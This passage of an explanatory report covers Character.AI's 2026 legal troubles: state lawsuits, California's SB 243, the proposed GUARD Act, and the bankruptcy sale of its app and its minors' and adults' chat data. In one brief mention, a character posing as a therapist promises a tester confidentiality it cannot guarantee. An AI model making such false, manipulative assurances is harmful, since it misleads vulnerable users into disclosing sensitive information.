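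Among the safety measures that the company outlined in 2026, Giella lists resources for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, stronger monitoring of conversations, and a way for users to block one another. She doesn't mention the lab. The first two measures build on the filters and crisis messages of 2024. With all three in place, adults and teenagers who passed as adults could still use open-ended chat.

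## Whether the limits bind: state action, new laws and the 2026 bankruptcy

Character.AI chose to end open-ended chat for minors without a court order, so it could bring the feature back. The terms of its settlement with the families are secret, so outsiders don't know whether the company promised them anything about the product. In 2026, regulators asked courts to impose limits, a California law on companion chatbots took effect, and the company went bankrupt and put itself up for sale.

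### Regulators

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8, 2026. The state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content, violence, substance abuse and self-harm, and misled parents about the risks. It also alleges that the service lacked effective age verification, parental controls and content filters, and that the company collected children's data without verifiable parental consent. According to State AG Report, Kentucky wants civil penalties, disgorgement (giving up profits from unlawful conduct), legal fees and an injunction.

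The injunction matters most for whether the limits last, because it could forbid Character.AI from reopening chat to minors, while a penalty punishes past conduct. Violating an injunction is contempt of court.

The case was still in progress when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but governments may keep enforcing their regulatory laws. Kentucky can therefore continue to seek an injunction, although it would have to join the other creditors to collect any money. More seriously, an injunction against Character Technologies might not bind a company that buys the app, so Kentucky might have to sue the new owner over its later conduct.

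Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine petitioned the Commonwealth Court on May 1, 2026, over characters posing as professionals (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). An order against fake doctors would protect all users, including a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult, and would go further than the warnings Character.AI had put on such characters. But it would not address dependence on a character who claims only to be a friend.

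In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they enforce age limits. The FTC can demand this information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the order doesn't require them to change their products. Their answers might include the error rates that Character.AI never published.

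### What the laws require

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. When the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, it must:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

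The operator must also have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service, for users of any age. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 requires much less than Character.AI has done. A company could give 14-year-olds unlimited open-ended chat and still comply. The law's three-hour reminder is also less frequent than the hourly notice Character.AI introduced in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

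The law's special duties toward minors also apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. An operator clearly knows this if the user enters a birth date that makes them under 18, but it's less clear whether a prediction from an age model counts as knowledge. If it does, a company that tries to detect minors takes on more duties than one that accepts whatever age users enter, which could discourage companies from trying.

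The GUARD Act, the federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal announced in October 2025, would go further than Character.AI's own measures, but it won't bind companies until Congress passes it. As introduced, it would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age by something better than a typed birth date.

| | Character.AI from November 2025 | SB 243 | GUARD Act, as introduced |
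|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat for minors | Ended | Allowed, with safeguards | Banned for AI companions |
| Age checks | A model estimates age, and users it flags can appeal | None required | Every user |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody outside the company | Injured users | Federal and state attorneys general |

The most important difference is in the age checks. The GUARD Act would require them for the teenagers Character.AI's age model missed, but also for millions of adults who have done nothing to suggest they are children.

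A legal ban would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. Companion chatbots fall between these two cases, and the Garcia case ended before any court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. A company's own age limit avoids this problem because the First Amendment restricts only governments.

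Chatbot safety laws in several more states take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). A new owner could still restore chat for teenagers under any of these laws that resemble SB 243, but not under any that resemble the GUARD Act.

### The bankruptcy and the states' conditions

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs.

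Ending chat for teenagers may have contributed to the 2026 bankruptcy by driving away some users. It can't be the whole explanation, because Character.AI was already spending far more than it earned from subscriptions when Garcia sued in 2024.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice listing nine conditions for anyone who bought the app or its user data. Among the conditions that Rijo describes are:

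- effective age checks
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training of models on chats beyond what users agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account, so that nobody has to repeat them on each device

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general pointed out that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future buyer could reverse them.

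The notice warned buyers but imposed no obligations, and Bot Mutiny noted that it wasn't a formal objection to a sale. The template contract for buyers that Character Technologies filed on November 5 included none of the nine conditions, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The template did provide that objections or investigations by attorneys general wouldn't count as a serious deterioration in what the buyer was getting.

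The states had more success getting a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers' personal data but can't veto the sale. US bankruptcy law calls for one when a company wants to sell personal data in a way its own privacy policy ruled out. The judge must then consider the circumstances of the sale and whether it would break other laws. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, appointed Lucy L. Thomson on November 18. She had less than two weeks before the auction to look into millions of people's chats.

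### The buyer and the contract

On November 14, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, the brand, the AI models and the user data. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day, Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). This type of opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price for the auction. In return, it usually gets a fee if outbid, in this case $350,000.

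Character Technologies asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that the name would reveal the backer's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the company disclose the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reported that the US Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the choice of opening bidder, which doesn't mean that they approved of the sale.

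The two companies signed a contract on November 16. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, compared it with the template and found new promises about users' consent, age assurance and minors. Character Technologies made these promises to the buyer, and they expire when the sale closes. Such promises assure a buyer that it is getting what it paid for, but they don't give teenagers or their parents any right to hold the new owner to the same standard.

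The buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety after the closing. The contract also depends on a court order that:

- lets users' data move without asking for their consent again
- clears the buyer of liability for conversations that took place before the sale
- imposes no duties on the buyer that it hasn't accepted

The last of these makes it risky for the judge to impose a condition such as a permanent ban on open-ended chat for minors, since the buyer might withdraw. A backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, offered almost as much, so losing the buyer would matter less, but Immersive might object to the same conditions.

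The new owner would still have to follow SB 243, and Kentucky or any other state could sue it for its own conduct. But where the law requires less than the 2025 ban did, the new owner could do only the legal minimum.

A buyer that wanted to keep the current safeguards might also have trouble running them, because the people who understand them could be working for Disney by then. Disney is buying a license to some of Character.AI's technology and has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, Harrison Dupré reported. Filters and age models need constant attention because users find ways around them and the chatbots change.

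### How much the buyer is paying

Press reports gave several prices for the sale. They describe different stages of the bidding, and one concerns a separate deal:

| Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening bid in cash, before liabilities it would take over |
| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid |
| Over $32 million | The winning bid including non-cash consideration |
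| $20 million | Disney's separate license |

The company announced the auction result on December 2. The sale totaled $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026), so the non-cash part is worth over $7 million. Immersive Holdings had offered $22.5 million in cash plus non-cash consideration, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

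Character Technologies said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which helps explain the hurry to sell. A one-month delay would use up about a third of the winning bid's cash. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) still called for the court to pause the sale of the data and models until the court could establish how the company had built the models. Creditors would pay for that pause, and a long one might lead to the shutdown the company had warned about.

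A shutdown would stop the app from harming teenagers. It would also take the service away from adults who enjoy it, and it wouldn't by itself settle what happens to the chats.

### What happens to minors' data

On November 20, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale. They said the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including those of declared minors, along with IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. They asked the court to exclude at least children's chats and other sensitive data. They also argued that the platform itself couldn't be transferred without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, according to Hong.

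The Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit users' chats, as Rijo reported in *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). People had told characters posing as therapists about self-harm and eating disorders. One of these characters promised a tester that anything they shared would stay between the two of them.

Character.AI responded in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement said that the buyer wanted to run the platform, and that user data was being transferred so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It added that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

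The company now says it will keep children's chats out of the sale, which is a real concession to the states that had asked for this. The defense of moving adults' data is also reasonable up to a point, since someone who has spent two years writing a story with a character would presumably like to keep it. But the terms Hong described before the auction did not stop the buyer from reselling the data later. The exclusion of minors' accounts suggests that the final deal may be stricter.

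The exclusion can only cover minors whom the company has identified. If a 14-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old and the age model never flagged them, Character.AI treats the account as an adult's. The account would go to the buyer with all its chats. Rijo reports that the states warned of this risk in October, saying the company might have classified children's data as adult data.

Another likely gap is users who have since turned 18. Someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 is an adult by the end of 2026. "Under-18 users" would most naturally mean people who are under 18 now, which would leave this person's teenage chats in the sale. The attorneys general's objection was broader and covered chats that users created *when they were minors*. Character.AI could close this gap fairly easily for anyone who gave a true birth date, by comparing it with the date of each chat.

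The sale includes models that Character.AI trained on users' conversations. Deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and Jones points out that people can sometimes extract personal information from a trained model.

The states therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models, including a 2022 order against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its children's weight-loss program Kurbo. Garcia's lawyers had asked for a similar remedy in 2024. The remedy would be drastic here, because the buyer can't run a chatbot service without a model, though it could perhaps substitute an open one. But Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are reliable,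 the court may be able to tell which models are affected. Jones wants a thorough review of them before any sale.

Character.AI didn't say in its announcement what would happen to the under-18 accounts it was holding back, or whether teenagers could open new ones under the new owner. A 15-year-old who loses an account, with its Stories and old conversations, may well sign up again by claiming to be an adult.

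As of December 6, 2026, neither the sale to Smirks and Pangs nor Disney's license was final. Judge Shannon was due to hear arguments on December 7 and 8 and could still add conditions to the sale or refuse it. The company expected to close both deals around December 31, the day before the new state chatbot laws take effect.
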